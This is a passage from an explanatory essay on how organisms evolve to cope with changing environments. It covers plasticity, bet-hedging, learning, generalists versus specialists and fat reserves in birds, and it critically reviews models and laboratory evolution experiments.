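Without good cues, the outcome depended on how much of the temperature cycle one animal experienced. When the cycle lasted one generation, every animal met the full range of temperatures, and medium insulation was the best compromise. When it lasted three generations, each animal lived through mostly warm or mostly cold conditions but could not predict which, so the winning genotypes produced both heavily and lightly insulated offspring. Diversifying still won in cycles of 100 generations, and adaptive tracking won only when change was much slower.

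### Populations that lose their cue

The researchers then moved the evolved populations to neighboring conditions and let their numbers rise or fall for 1,000 generations. A perfectly matched animal now had 2.2 offspring on average, and others had proportionally fewer. Populations usually coped with a change, even a fairly large one, if the same response still suited the new conditions. They often collapsed if the new conditions favored a different response.

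In one example, populations with reversible plasticity lived in an environment that cycled once per generation, and P fell from 0.3 to 0.2. The animals kept adjusting their insulation to a cue that had become too poor, and averaged less than one offspring each. Most such populations died out before the mutations they needed arose, though a few recovered.

The correlation between cue and temperature fell by more than P did. Botero and colleagues describe P as that correlation, but they drew each cue from a normal distribution with mean P × E and standard deviation (1 − P)/3, where E is the temperature, so P equals the correlation only at 0 and 1. For this temperature cycle, the correlation fell from about 0.67 to about 0.47. The cue still carried some information, but the better match it allowed no longer made up for the fitness lost through plasticity.

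The new conditions were themselves part of the danger. By the model's formulas, an animal with permanently medium insulation in a one-generation cycle gets about 46 percent of the maximum payoff, or 1.02 offspring. That is barely enough to replace it, so even a well-adapted bet-hedging population had almost no margin.

The remaining danger came from the genetic changes that a switch required. Switching from plasticity to bet-hedging required changes in almost every gene in the model. Switching between reversible and irreversible plasticity required changes in little more than one, and populations were much more likely to survive it. A move to more predictable conditions could also be deadly if it crossed a boundary between strategies, because many of the mutations that lead toward plasticity are harmful until other mutations accompany them.

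The extinction rates probably don't carry over to nature, because the simulated populations were genetically almost uniform and wild ones usually have more variation for selection to act on. But the example shows how narrow a plastic organism's flexibility can be. These animals could handle any temperature in their range as long as the cue remained good enough.

### When learning pays

The simulated animals inherited both the meaning of their cue and the ability to respond to it. An animal that learns has to find out during its own life which events go together. In 1991 the behavioral ecologist David Stephens asked which patterns of change would make learning worthwhile. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarizes his answer as saying that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one.

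A hypothetical bird chooses between red and blue berries 20 times in its life. One color is more nourishing. A coin toss decides which color that is in each generation, and it stays the same for the bird's whole life. On average, a bird that always eats red makes the better choice 10 times. A bird that tries red once, and switches to blue if red is less nourishing, makes the better choice 19.5 times on average.

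If red is better in 95 percent of generations, the learner averages 19.95 good choices and the red-eater averages 19. Learning then gains less than one berry, which may not outweigh its drawbacks. If the better color instead changes at random from one meal to the next, learning gains nothing, because both birds average 10.

Experience can also mislead. Let f be the probability that the usual best option is best in a given generation, and r the probability that an animal's experience points it to the right option. An animal with a fixed preference is right with probability f, and one that follows its experience is right with probability r. If learning has a cost c, measured on the same scale, selection favors it when

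r > f + c

With two options and complete unpredictability, r and f are both 0.5, and an animal that learns gains nothing and ends up worse off than one that doesn't. A changeable world, where f is low, favors learning only if r is high enough.

### Breeding flies in different kinds of change

Stephens and his doctoral student Aimee Dunlap tested this reasoning by letting fruit flies evolve under controlled conditions. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) describes two such experiments. In one, populations evolved for 30 generations under different combinations of the reliability of experience and the fixity of the best action, which correspond to r and f. Learning evolved under some combinations and non-learning under others, and neither quantity alone determined the outcome.

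The other experiment lasted 40 generations and tested which cues flies would evolve to learn about. Quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, could go with a particular odor or a particular color. The researchers tried different combinations of odor and color reliability. Populations for which odors had been reliable evolved to learn better about odors, and likewise for colors.

Biologists call such a bias prepared learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* gives the example of rats, which easily associate stomach illness with a taste but not with a light or a sound. In the fly experiment, the flies improved at learning from the particular cues that had been worth learning from. This suggests how such a bias can arise, and it weakens the idea that changeable conditions produce better learners in general. But the experiment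 covered forty generations and two kinds of cue, so it can't rule out the evolution of more general learning.

Reliable cues also help animals within their lifetimes. In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, female seed beetles searched an arena for seeds that other beetles had not already infested. Females with a reliable cue found these seeds faster than females with an unreliable cue or none, improved more quickly over five runs and laid more eggs. Selection could act on that difference, but the result does not show that learning evolved because of it.

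Evidence as direct as the fly experiments is rare. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus among theorists that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to when learning evolves. They explain that few people have tested this because comparing living species requires many assumptions about unrecorded past environments. The evolved flies are no longer available for further tests, because the populations were lost when Dunlap's laboratory shut down during the pandemic, according to *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page on the laboratory's site, Cognition on the Wing.

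### What plasticity costs

If plasticity had no drawbacks, every organism might be able to adopt the best phenotype for every situation. In an influential 1998 review, Thomas DeWitt and colleagues distinguished the costs of plasticity from its limits. Plasticity has a cost when a plastic organism has lower fitness than a fixed one with the same phenotype. The plastic organism may have to maintain sensory organs or spend time gathering information. It may also develop less precisely, and the genes that make it plastic may have harmful side effects.

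A limit means that the plastic organism cannot produce as good a phenotype as a specialist can. Its cue may be unreliable, or its response may come too late, as when a water flea starts to grow a helmet after predators have begun to feed. The plastic organism may also be unable to produce phenotypes as extreme as the specialist's.

Learning has several of these drawbacks. A young animal that has to learn what to eat does badly at first and spends time on trials that an animal with the right instincts could spend eating. Fruit flies bred for better learning became worse at competing for food as larvae and lived shorter lives as adults. Forming long-term memories can itself shorten a fly's life and make it lay fewer eggs.

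These costs affect where plasticity evolves. When Botero and colleagues doubled them in their model, plasticity needed more predictable conditions to outcompete other strategies.

### How a flexible trait becomes fixed

Costs also help to explain why organisms can lose plasticity once conditions become stable. In the 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some of them to develop wings without one small vein. He bred from these flies, and after about 14 generations of this selection, some flies lacked the vein even without the heat. Waddington called the process genetic assimilation.

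By breeding from the most responsive flies, Waddington had accumulated genetic variants that made the vein easier to lose, until some flies lost it without heat. They had not inherited a change that heat had made to their parents' bodies. Joschinski and Bonte describe how the same process could happen in the wild. After the environment shifts, selection favors plastic individuals that can reach the new phenotype, and their plasticity gives the population time to adapt. If the new conditions last, other phenotypes are no longer used, and selection for consistency can then make the new phenotype develop regardless of cues.

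The same could happen to the berry-eating birds if red berries became permanently better. Birds hatched with a preference for red would avoid the early mistakes that learners make, so the preference would tend to spread. An unused ability to learn about berry color would then be purely a disadvantage.

Learning can also slow this process. If every bird discovers the better color after one taste, the preference it hatched with makes little difference to its survival, so selection on that preference is weak. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, warn that treating behavior as either learned or innate ignores such interactions. In experimental evolution with fruit flies, learning has sped up genetic change in some circumstances and slowed it in others. The wider evidence on whether plasticity helps populations adapt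 is contradictory, according to Vinton, Gascoigne and colleagues in *Plasticity's role in adaptive evolution depends on environmental change components*.

### From responding to randomizing

Joschinski and Bonte propose that plasticity and diversifying bet-hedging are opposite ends of one continuum, which they call "information reliance". Their argument concerns how a genotype's variation is distributed. For example, three genotypes of an annual plant might differ in how their seeds respond to autumn rain. Wet and dry autumns are equally common, and half of each genotype's seeds germinate, averaged over many years.

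| Genotype | Germinates after a wet autumn | Germinates after a dry autumn | Variance within autumns | Variance between autumns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Diversifying | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

If a fraction p of the seeds germinates in a given autumn, the variance among those seeds is p(1 − p). For the mixed genotype, this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both kinds of autumn. The difference between autumns adds 0.09, for a total of 0.25. The total is the same in every row, so a genotype that becomes more responsive to rain must become less random, and vice versa. The best balance depends on how well autumn rain predicts the following season.

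Joschinski and Bonte place conservative bet-hedging outside this continuum, on a separate axis along which a genotype shifts its average phenotype toward safety.

Plasticity and bet-hedging can even share a mechanism. Joschinski and Bonte cite an experiment by Colin Maxwell and Paul Magwene in which engineered yeast evolved to respond to estradiol, a hormone with no bearing on the yeast's fitness. This plastic response worked as a hedge because it kept the cells varied while their environment fluctuated.

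Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals*, found mixtures of signal-driven and random switching in a model of cells facing occasional stress. A cell could switch to a protected state, in which it grew more slowly but survived stress better. One gene set the probability of switching after a warning signal, and another set the probability without one. When the signal was highly reliable, the best genotype switched often after warnings and seldom without them. As the signal became less reliable, the best genotype responded less to warnings and switched more at random. Needless switches also rose, from about 11 percent of cases to about 28 percent when the signal carried no information.

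This smooth shift seems to conflict with the sharp boundaries that Botero and colleagues found. One likely reason is that cells in the first model could change their two probabilities gradually, and the ability to respond carried no separate fitness penalty. In the insulated animals, plasticity reduced fitness as soon as it was switched on, and several genes had to change together. So even when the possible strategies form a continuum, a population may not be able to evolve safely from one end to the other.

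The proposal also makes an ambiguity in Premise 1 easier to see. Joschinski and Bonte call a genotype "fixed" if it produces the same phenotype every time and "flexible" if it doesn't, so the plastic plant and the diversifying plant both count as flexible. But only the plastic plant is flexible in anything like the sense people mean when they call an intelligent animal flexible.

### Too little to go on

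An animal that responds to an uninformative cue matches its environment no better than one that acts at random, and it also uses whatever resources responding requires. Selection should therefore favor ignoring such cues, as it did in Botero and colleagues' simulations. Learning has the same weakness, because experience of one random event does not help the animal predict the next.

Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Unpredictability can select for hedging even when it is extreme, but it selects for learning and other intelligent responses only while some regularity remains. Conditions have to change too much between generations for inherited instructions to suffice, yet stay regular enough within a lifetime for an individual to benefit from what it observes. Making an environment less predictable can therefore either create or remove the conditions that favor learning.

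Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, tested how unpredictability affects plasticity. They kept nine populations of fruit flies for 11 generations, three at a constant 27 °C, three in a regular daily cycle between 21 and 33 °C, and three with the same temperatures in a random order. They had predicted that unpredictable variation would favor mechanisms that maximize flexibility, such as greater plasticity or diversifying bet-hedging.

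Vinton and colleagues found no evolved difference in plasticity. Survival and egg-laying changed with temperature in much the same way in all the populations. When tested straight from their home conditions, flies from the random regime had a death rate about 21 percent higher than flies from the constant one. After two generations in a shared environment, that difference was no longer detectable, but the flies from the random regime laid about 25 percent fewer eggs. The researchers suggest that the lower egg-laying might be conservative bet-hedging, or that coping with stress diverted energy from reproduction.

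Eleven generations may have been too few for plasticity to change, and the random regime was not completely unpredictable. The researchers reshuffled the temperatures every Monday and repeated the same daily sequence all week, so a fly could in principle have used one day to predict the next. The evidence from other organisms is clearer. Vinton and colleagues cite experiments in which unpredictable conditions led populations of *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga that lives in salty water, to evolve less plasticity.

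## Generalists and specialists in fluctuating environments

An organism without useful cues can still cope with change if its body works tolerably well in all the conditions it meets. Almost every natural environment varies, so in the 1960s Richard Levins asked why every species isn't a generalist. The usual answer, according to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, is that a generalist does worse than a specialist in the specialist's own conditions.

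### Trade-offs between breadth and peak performance

Levins imagined a graph whose two axes show fitness in two different conditions. Each possible type of organism is a point, and the outer edge of the points shows the best achievable combinations of fitness. If the edge bows outward, a type in the middle gives up little peak performance and does well in both conditions, but it does poorly in both if the edge bows inward.

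Suppose wet and dry conditions are equally common. A specialist has a fitness of 1 in its own condition and 0.4 in the other, while a generalist has fitness g in both. If a genotype's carriers are always spread evenly over wet and dry ground, each specialist averages 0.7, so the generalist outcompetes them only if g is above 0.7.

If the whole population has wet weather one year and dry weather the next, a specialist's geometric mean fitness is √(1 × 0.4), or about 0.63. A generalist with g = 0.65 now beats either specialist. But it still loses to a genotype that produces equal numbers of wet and dry specialists, because that genotype has an average fitness of 0.7 every year.

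A coarse-grained environment therefore doesn't favor generalists automatically. When the trade-off is severe, it favors diversifying bet-hedging instead. Levins reached the same conclusion for environments that change over time: costly generalism can lead to a single specialist where the grain is fine and to several where it is coarse. (He used "fine-grained" in the within-lifetime sense, but the calculation is the same so long as an individual's successes add up.)

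### When conditions change within a lifetime

In the example, each plant lived through only one kind of weather. Many organisms experience several conditions in turn, and the best strategy then depends on how their successes and failures combine. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2020) modeled two ways they can combine in *Generalists versus specialists in fluctuating environments*.

Effects are additive if an animal's gains sum over its life, as with food. In that case, a genotype whose carriers are all similar generalists does as well as one that produces a mixture of specialists. If half the available food is seeds and half is insects, the birds get the same total whether they all eat both or half eat only seeds and half eat only insects.

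Survival probabilities multiply across periods if an animal has to survive one period to reach the next. Suppose every animal faces one hot season and one cold season. A specialist survives its preferred season with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, while a generalist survives each with probability 0.5. Both types average 0.5 per season, but only 9 percent of specialists survive both seasons, compared with 25 percent of generalists. Producing a mixture of specialists doesn't help, since each still has to survive its bad season.

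Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen found that multiplicative effects always favor generalists. Selection for geometric mean fitness makes individuals more generalist than would be best for their own expected success, and this extra breadth is conservative bet-hedging. Effects were also multiplicative in Botero and colleagues' insulation model, where each mismatch with the temperature reduced an animal's payoff by a proportion. This helps explain why medium insulation won when every animal met the full range of temperatures.

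Variation within a lifetime can favor specialists instead when its effects add up. The biologist George Gilchrist found this in a 1995 model of how selection shapes an animal's performance at different temperatures. For example, a lizard that specializes in warmth might catch 12 insects an hour when it is warm and none when it is cool, while a generalist catches 5 an hour in both conditions. Over six warm hours and six cool ones, the specialist catches 72 insects and the generalist 60. If warm and cool periods each lasted whole generations, the specialist would starve in the first cool one. *Adaptive evolution shapes the present-day distribution of the thermal sensitivity*, an analysis of how population growth depends on temperature, also predicts generalists mainly where temperature fluctuates across generations.

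*Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity* reports that very slow and very fast temperature fluctuations typically favor specialists, while fluctuations of moderate speed favor generalists. When change is very slow, one specialist can replace another through adaptive tracking.

### The rising-tide strategy

A lineage can also respond to fluctuation by taking more risk. *A continuum of biological adaptations to environmental fluctuation* (2019) describes the opposite of bet-hedging, a "rising-tide" strategy with a higher average growth rate and a higher variance than its competitors.

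A riskier strategy can win even when long-run success depends on the geometric mean of growth. Suppose a cautious genotype multiplies by 1.05 every year, while a riskier one multiplies by 1.4 in good years and 0.8 in bad ones. If good and bad years are equally common, the riskier genotype has a geometric mean of about 1.058 and slowly overtakes the cautious one. If it instead multiplied by 1.5 in good years and 0.7 in bad ones, its arithmetic mean would still be 1.1, but its geometric mean would fall to about 1.025 and it would lose.

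The 2019 models covered organisms with overlapping generations, in populations that grow and compete for limited room. Which strategy evolved depended on how good conditions were on average, how quickly they fluctuated, and whether the populations changed continuously or in discrete steps. So fluctuation alone does not predict that caution will evolve.

### Whether breadth really has a cost

These models assume a trade-off, but biologists have not consistently found one. *The problem of mediocre generalists* reviews measurements of how well viruses grow on different hosts. In some cases, viruses that did better on one host did worse on another. In others, growth on the two hosts was unrelated, or viruses that did better on one also did better on the other.

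A badly adapted organism can improve in every condition at once. Experiments with yeast suggest that this stops at a limit, called a Pareto front, beyond which a gain in one condition requires a loss in another. A population far from the limit can therefore become more general without doing worse in any condition, and the trade-off appears only as it approaches the limit. In one bacterial experiment, generalists at first adapted to several food sources as fast as specialists did, but then fell behind.

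Generalists can also be at a disadvantage without any direct trade-off. If an insect species lives on two plants and each generation meets only one of them, selection acts on the genes for using each plant only in the generations that meet it. Harmful mutations in those genes therefore last longer, and helpful ones spread more slowly, than in a specialist, whose genes for using its single host face selection in every generation.

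Researchers have looked for both kinds of cost in a long-running experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. After 20,000 generations on one food source, the bacteria had lost much of their ability to use others. Most of the loss came soon after they adapted to their own food, as expected from a trade-off, and populations with high mutation rates had not lost more than the rest. But other researchers tested a wider range of nutrients and found that, by 50,000 generations, the populations with high mutation rates had lost more, which accumulated mutations could explain.

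### Yeast that alternated between stresses

The most highly replicated of these fluctuation experiments shows how much outcomes can vary under the same conditions. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) tracked 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations. Each lineage had a short DNA "barcode" so that the researchers could count its descendants.

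Half the lineages faced salt and half faced copper. Some lived at a constant 0, 40 or 80 percent of the dose that would kill the original yeast. The others switched daily between two concentrations, such as 0 and 80 percent. The researchers then measured how much each lineage's fitness had changed, both without the chemical and at the 80 percent dose.

To judge whether generalists had lost performance by gaining breadth, they plotted these two changes against each other and drew a straight line between the average for specialists kept at 0 percent and the average for those kept at 80 percent. Only lineages below the line had given up performance for breadth.

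| Chemical | Clearly below the line | No clear difference | Clearly above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 58 of 105 (55%) | 30 (29%) | 17 (16%) |
| Copper | 46 of 88 (52%) | 34 (39%) | 8 (9%) |

Slightly more than half of the lineages from fluctuating conditions were at a disadvantage because they were generalists. About one in eight lay above the line, and some of these could outcompete specialists in the specialists' own conditions. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that fluctuation may allow lineages to evolve useful combinations of traits that would be hard to reach under constant selection.

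The copper results also suggest that generalists' disadvantage doesn't always come from a direct trade-off. Yeast that adapted to constant high copper did no worse without it, yet most of the generalists still lagged behind the specialists. The generalists had spent only half their time in each condition, so they may just have adapted more slowly. If so, some might have caught up in a longer experiment.

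The concentrations alternated every day, so the experiment tested variability rather than unpredictability. Separating the two would require comparing regular and irregular change.

### Regular and random switching

Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*. They evolved 24 populations of *E. coli* for about 600 generations while switching them between 15 °C and 43 °C, both stressful for a bacterium that grows best at 37 °C. The temperature switched at random for eight populations and periodically for the other 16, half of them quickly and half slowly.

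The researchers took one representative strain from each final population and compared its growth with its ancestor's. They called the strain a generalist if it grew significantly faster at both temperatures and a specialist if it did so at only one. They concluded that periodic switching favored generalists and random switching favored specialists.

Their statistics only partly support this. Generalists were more common under periodic switching, but the p-value was 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. There is no good evidence that random switching favored specialists (p = 0.67).

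The design also makes it hard to tell why the periodic regimes produced more generalists. In those regimes, the temperature changed only once the culture became cloudy enough, so the bacteria had to multiply at each temperature before they could leave it. In the random regime, the temperature changed after a random interval of 3 to 5 hours at 43 °C or 5 to 15 hours at 15 °C, whether or not the bacteria had grown. A strain that grew poorly in the cold could wait until the heat returned. The periodic regimes may have produced more generalists because they required growth at both temperatures, rather than because their changes were regular.

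Two populations from the slow periodic regime did adapt to the sequence itself and came to depend on heat coming before cold. After a spell at 43 °C, they grew at 15 °C at least as well as their ancestors, but after a spell at 15 °C, they grew more slowly at that temperature.

Boyer, Hérissant and Sherlock (2021), in *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution*, reported nearly the opposite in yeast, where random switching tended to favor generalists. They grew yeast for 192 generations in eight sequences of conditions. Most sequences switched between a medium with glucose and the antifungal drug fluconazole and a drug-free medium with glycerol and ethanol.

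The order of the conditions probably explains part of this result. When yeast spent 48 generations with the drug and then 144 without it, the successful strains did well with the drug but no better than their ancestors without it. When the order was reversed, generalists evolved. One of the random sequences also began with 144 drug-free generations, and it produced strains like those from the reversed regular sequence. Because there was only one population in each sequence, the experiment can't separate the effect of randomness from that of the particular order chance produced.

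Switching between media also produced a trade-off that did not appear in steady conditions. Boyer and colleagues tested the evolved yeast strains for 40 uninterrupted generations in each medium and found no particular relationship between success in one and success in the other. When the yeast switched between short periods in each, strains that did better in one medium tended to do worse in the other. The researchers suggest that the change of medium itself was the difficulty, perhaps because some strains took longer to resume growth.

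Other results suggest that random change can produce good generalists, but not that it does so better than regular change. *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, a review of selection experiments on temperature, describes populations of the single-celled *Paramecium caudatum* that faced random daily switches between high and low temperatures. They evolved to do at least as well as the specialists for each temperature. *Extent of adaptation is not limited by unpredictability of the environment* (2018) found that unpredictability did not limit how far *E. coli* adapted when conditions fluctuated between very different kinds of stress.

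### Mites that failed to become generalists

Fluctuation can also wipe out a population before it adapts. In *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist in a seasonal source*, Laska, Magalhães and colleagues (2021) studied the wheat curl mite, a tiny crop pest that loses its main host every year at harvest. They moved 30 populations between wheat and smooth brome, a wild grass, every three generations. Each population began with about 300 mites from a genetically varied stock.

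All 30 populations died out within 22 generations, half of them within about 7.5. The 33 populations kept only on brome died out even sooner, while none of the 10 kept only on wheat did. The mites could survive on brome for a few generations but not maintain their numbers. In the field, that may be long enough for them to reach the next wheat crop, so a specialist can survive in a seasonal environment without becoming a generalist.

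The outcome was very different when the second host plant was less harsh. In *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022) used the same genetic type of mite and the same three-generation schedule, but alternated wheat with barley. In a two-week test after 45 generations, these mites produced nearly three times as many descendants on barley as the original population did, and did no worse on wheat.

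Some disadvantages of being a generalist took longer to appear. At 45 generations, the generalists did as well on barley as mites that had lived only on barley. By 60 generations, they produced about 24 percent fewer descendants there than the barley specialists, because the specialists had continued to improve. On wheat, they produced about 42 percent fewer than the wheat specialists.

The wheat and barley experiment had the same schedule of change as the wheat and brome experiment, so the difference in outcome must come from the hosts. A population can't evolve into a generalist if one of the conditions destroys it first.

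### Preparation for new stresses

If fluctuating environments produce organisms that can handle anything, those organisms should also do better in conditions their ancestors never met. Several experiments have found this advantage, though it has limits.

*Fluctuating temperature leads to evolution of thermal generalism and preadaptation to novel environments* (Ketola, Mikonranta and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can infect many animals. Some strains evolved at a constant 31 °C and others under daily changes between 24 °C and 38 °C, with the same average. The strains from fluctuating temperatures grew better across a range of temperatures. They also grew better alongside viruses and predatory microbes that they had not been exposed to during the experiment, but their advantage was less clear against stressful chemicals. They became less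 harmful to fruit flies, which suggests that adapting to a wider range of conditions reduced their virulence.

In *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria* (2018), Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues tested a narrower claim in more species. They found that bacteria evolved under rapid changes between 20 °C and 40 °C generally tolerated such changes better than bacteria kept at 30 °C. This shows adaptation to a familiar kind of change, which is a weaker result than showing readiness for a new kind.

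In *Escherichia coli populations in unpredictably fluctuating environments evolve to face novel stresses*, Karve and colleagues (2015) grew bacteria for about 170 generations in broth whose acidity, salt and hydrogen peroxide levels they changed at random every day. The bacteria became no fitter under any of these three stresses. They did better in four new environments, though, even though tolerance of the original stresses had no known connection with success in the new environments.

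The likely explanation is that the bacteria had become better at pumping substances out of their cells. Such pumps can remove many different toxins, including antibiotics, so the bacteria could resist a new poison without any information about it. *Escherichia coli populations adapt to complex, unpredictable fluctuations by minimizing trade-offs* (2016) reports a longer experiment, of about 900 generations with combined stresses, in which populations adapted to unpredictable conditions while keeping the trade-offs between those conditions small.

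The mites that alternated between wheat and barley also did better on plants that were new to them. On rye they produced about 40 percent more descendants than mites raised only on wheat, and on brome more than 20 times as many. Skoracka and colleagues could not tell whether these mites had evolved an all-purpose defense or a collection of separate adaptations that happened to help. The test lasted only two weeks, or about two generations, and the brome populations in the earlier experiment took longer than that to decline, so the result doesn't show that the new generalists could live on brome permanently.

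Populations can gain an advantage in new conditions without having lived in a fluctuating environment. In Boyer and colleagues' experiment, yeast that had lived only in the drug-free medium also did better with fluconazole. How well a population handles a new stress depends partly on which mutations happened to help it in earlier conditions.

Adapting to fluctuation may make later evolution harder. Ketola and Kronholm (2023), in *Experimental evolution of evolutionary potential in fluctuating environments*, found that strains from fluctuating conditions had more non-genetic variation. Such variation can obscure the effects of useful genes, which makes selection on them less effective. A population could therefore survive a new stress well at first but adapt to it slowly.

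### How far the rule holds

It is reasonable to expect fluctuating environments to favor generalists when conditions change between generations at a moderate pace, organisms can survive in all of them, and being a generalist reduces fitness only slightly. The expectation is less reliable in other cases. Skoracka and colleagues note that most experiments have not clearly confirmed that varied environments produce generalists and constant ones produce specialists. In *Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists* (2013), for example, fruit flies from environments that varied over time laid more eggs at every temperature than other flies did, but variation in space did not produce generalists, and constant temperatures did not produce specialists.

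The length of an experiment can also affect whether trade-offs appear. Fasanello and colleagues cite a review of 40 studies that found trade-offs were less common when environments varied in time rather than space, and when populations had adapted for a shorter period. Some generalists that seem to have no trade-offs may therefore be populations that haven't yet reached the limits of their adaptation.

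The larger gap for Premise 1 is that much of this evidence compares changing environments with constant ones. It supports the claim that variability can select for breadth, but gives little reason to think that unpredictability does so more strongly than regular change. Breadth is also different from keeping options open. A bacterium with better pumps can survive more poisons, but it has not saved any resources or postponed any choice.

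## Reserves, hoards and safety margins

Stored fat and hidden seeds are closer to what Premise 2 describes. An animal that builds a reserve collects resources before it needs them, and may never need some of them.

### The small bird in winter

Small birds lose heat quickly because they have a large surface for their weight, and on a winter night they have to burn fat until morning to stay warm. Tits and chickadees, which weigh between 8 and 20 grams, spend most of a short winter day looking for food. Brodin (2025), in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, points out that they still carry much less fat than they could, because a heavy bird takes off more slowly and dodges less well when a hawk attacks. The safest weight is therefore an intermediate one that balances the risk of starving against the risk of being caught.

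Suppose that each unit of stored fat lowers a bird's chance of surviving the night by one percentage point, and that the bird starves if the night requires more fat than it has. If it stores S units, its chance of survival is

(1 − 0.01S) × P(need ≤ S)

where P(need ≤ S) is the probability that the night requires no more than S units. The numbers are far too grim for a real bird, but they make the trade-off easy to see.

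| What a night requires | Units stored | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 units | 10 | 90% |
| 8 or 12 units, equally likely | 8 | 46% |
| 8 or 12 units, equally likely | 12 | 88% |
| 8 units on nine nights in ten, 40 on the tenth | 8 | 83% |
| 8 units on nine nights in ten, 40 on the tenth | 40 | 60% |

An animal that always needs 10 units of reserves to survive the night does best to store 10. If it instead needs 8 or 12 with equal probability, the average is still 10, but it does best to store 12, because running short is fatal and the two extra units lower survival only slightly.

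A bird that stored enough for the rare 40-unit night would carry a dangerous weight every night, so it does better to store 8 units and starve when a 40-unit night comes. Storing 40 would be better only if such nights came more than about 35 percent of the time. If they still come one night in ten, preparing for them is worthwhile only if they require 17 units or fewer.

The bird that stores 12 units instead of 8 is using insurance. Its own average chance of survival goes up, so ordinary selection favors the larger store without any bet-hedging.

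Haaland and colleagues generalized this logic in a 2018 model of any trait for which fitness falls steeply on one side of the best value and gently on the other, as when too little fat is worse than too much. If carriers of a genotype vary around their average, some end up on the steep side, so the best average shifts toward the gentle side by a safety margin. They reported that the best margin rose from 0.044 to 0.153, 0.297 and 0.458 as the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1, 1.5 and 2, with both measured in units of the fitness curve's width. These margins maximize arithmetic mean fitness. Conservative bet-hedging can add a further shift if conditions also fluctuate between generations.

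The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper's formula and constants give margins of about 0.23, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.39. By that formula, the margin still grows with uncertainty, but more and more slowly, and it never exceeds about 0.41.

### Reserves with a target

A real animal can add to its reserves or draw on them from day to day. *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (Nettle, Andrews and Bateson, 2016) models an animal that finds food in each period with probability p. It uses one unit of energy per period and can eat up to 10 units when it finds food. With two units in reserve it is safe from starvation, with one it starves half the time, and with none it always starves. Each extra unit of weight adds 1 percent to its risk of dying from other causes, such as predators.

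The researchers found the best policy by working backward from the last period. For each level of reserves, they calculated how much the animal should eat to have the best chance of surviving that period. They then repeated this for each earlier period, assuming the animal would choose well afterward, until they had covered 100 periods.

If food was certain, the animal did best to eat only when its reserves fell to 2 units. This target rose to 4 units at p = 0.8 and to 7 units at p = 0.4. An animal with more than its target did best to skip meals and use up the excess. When the researchers made extra weight more dangerous, the target fell and varied less with the food supply. If the danger was great enough, a large reserve wasn't worth carrying, however unreliable the food supply was.

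*An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain* presents a different model that also has a target level of reserves, which is higher where food shortages tend to last longer.

### What real birds do

Birds closely adjust how much fat they carry to the danger of carrying it. In the late 1950s, pesticides wiped out sparrowhawks in much of central and eastern England. Researchers had been weighing great tits in Wytham Woods since 1947, and after the hawks disappeared, the tits gained 0.9 grams on average, about 5 percent of their lean weight. Brodin explains that the same individual birds had become heavier, so natural selection over generations was not the cause. When the hawks came back in the 1970s, the tits lost the extra weight. Elsewhere in Britain, great tits gained weight only where the hawks had disappeared. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger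 management* similarly links a fall in shorebirds' winter fat in recent decades to the recovery of birds of prey after the ban on the pesticide DDT.

Uncertain food has the opposite effect. In flocks of willow tits, dominant birds feed first and carry about half a gram less fat than their subordinates, whose access to food is less reliable. When Jan Ekman and Kristján Lilliendahl removed the dominant birds, the subordinates dropped to the weight the dominants had been. Captive greenfinches were given the same total amount of food either freely or at unpredictable times of day, and 10 of the 11 birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule.

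The weight gains are usually small. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) reports that starlings with unpredictable food typically gain about 3 percent, and that zebra finches do not gain at all. A bird also can't build a reserve if it can barely meet its daily needs. Starlings gained weight when an unpredictable schedule cut their feeding time by 29 percent, but lost weight when the cut was 40 percent.

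An animal can build these reserves without taking more from its surroundings. In one 19-week experiment, starlings on an unpredictable feeding schedule became fatter than the control birds while eating slightly less. They regrew feathers more slowly, and the protective ends of the chromosomes in their blood cells shortened faster, which suggests they were using less energy to maintain their bodies. *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* also found that starlings gained weight on less food.

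Most of these experiments made food both irregular and unpredictable, so they cannot show which of the two caused the weight gain. In one attempt to separate them, starlings that lost their food for four hours at random times gained no more weight than starlings that lost it at the same time each day. But the birds on the regular schedule may not have learned it.

In *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by warning some birds before taking their food away. They removed food from 16 starlings for five hours at a time, on 16 of 32 days. For half the birds, the inside of the food bowl turned green an hour beforehand. The others saw green just as often, but it didn't predict when they would lose their food.

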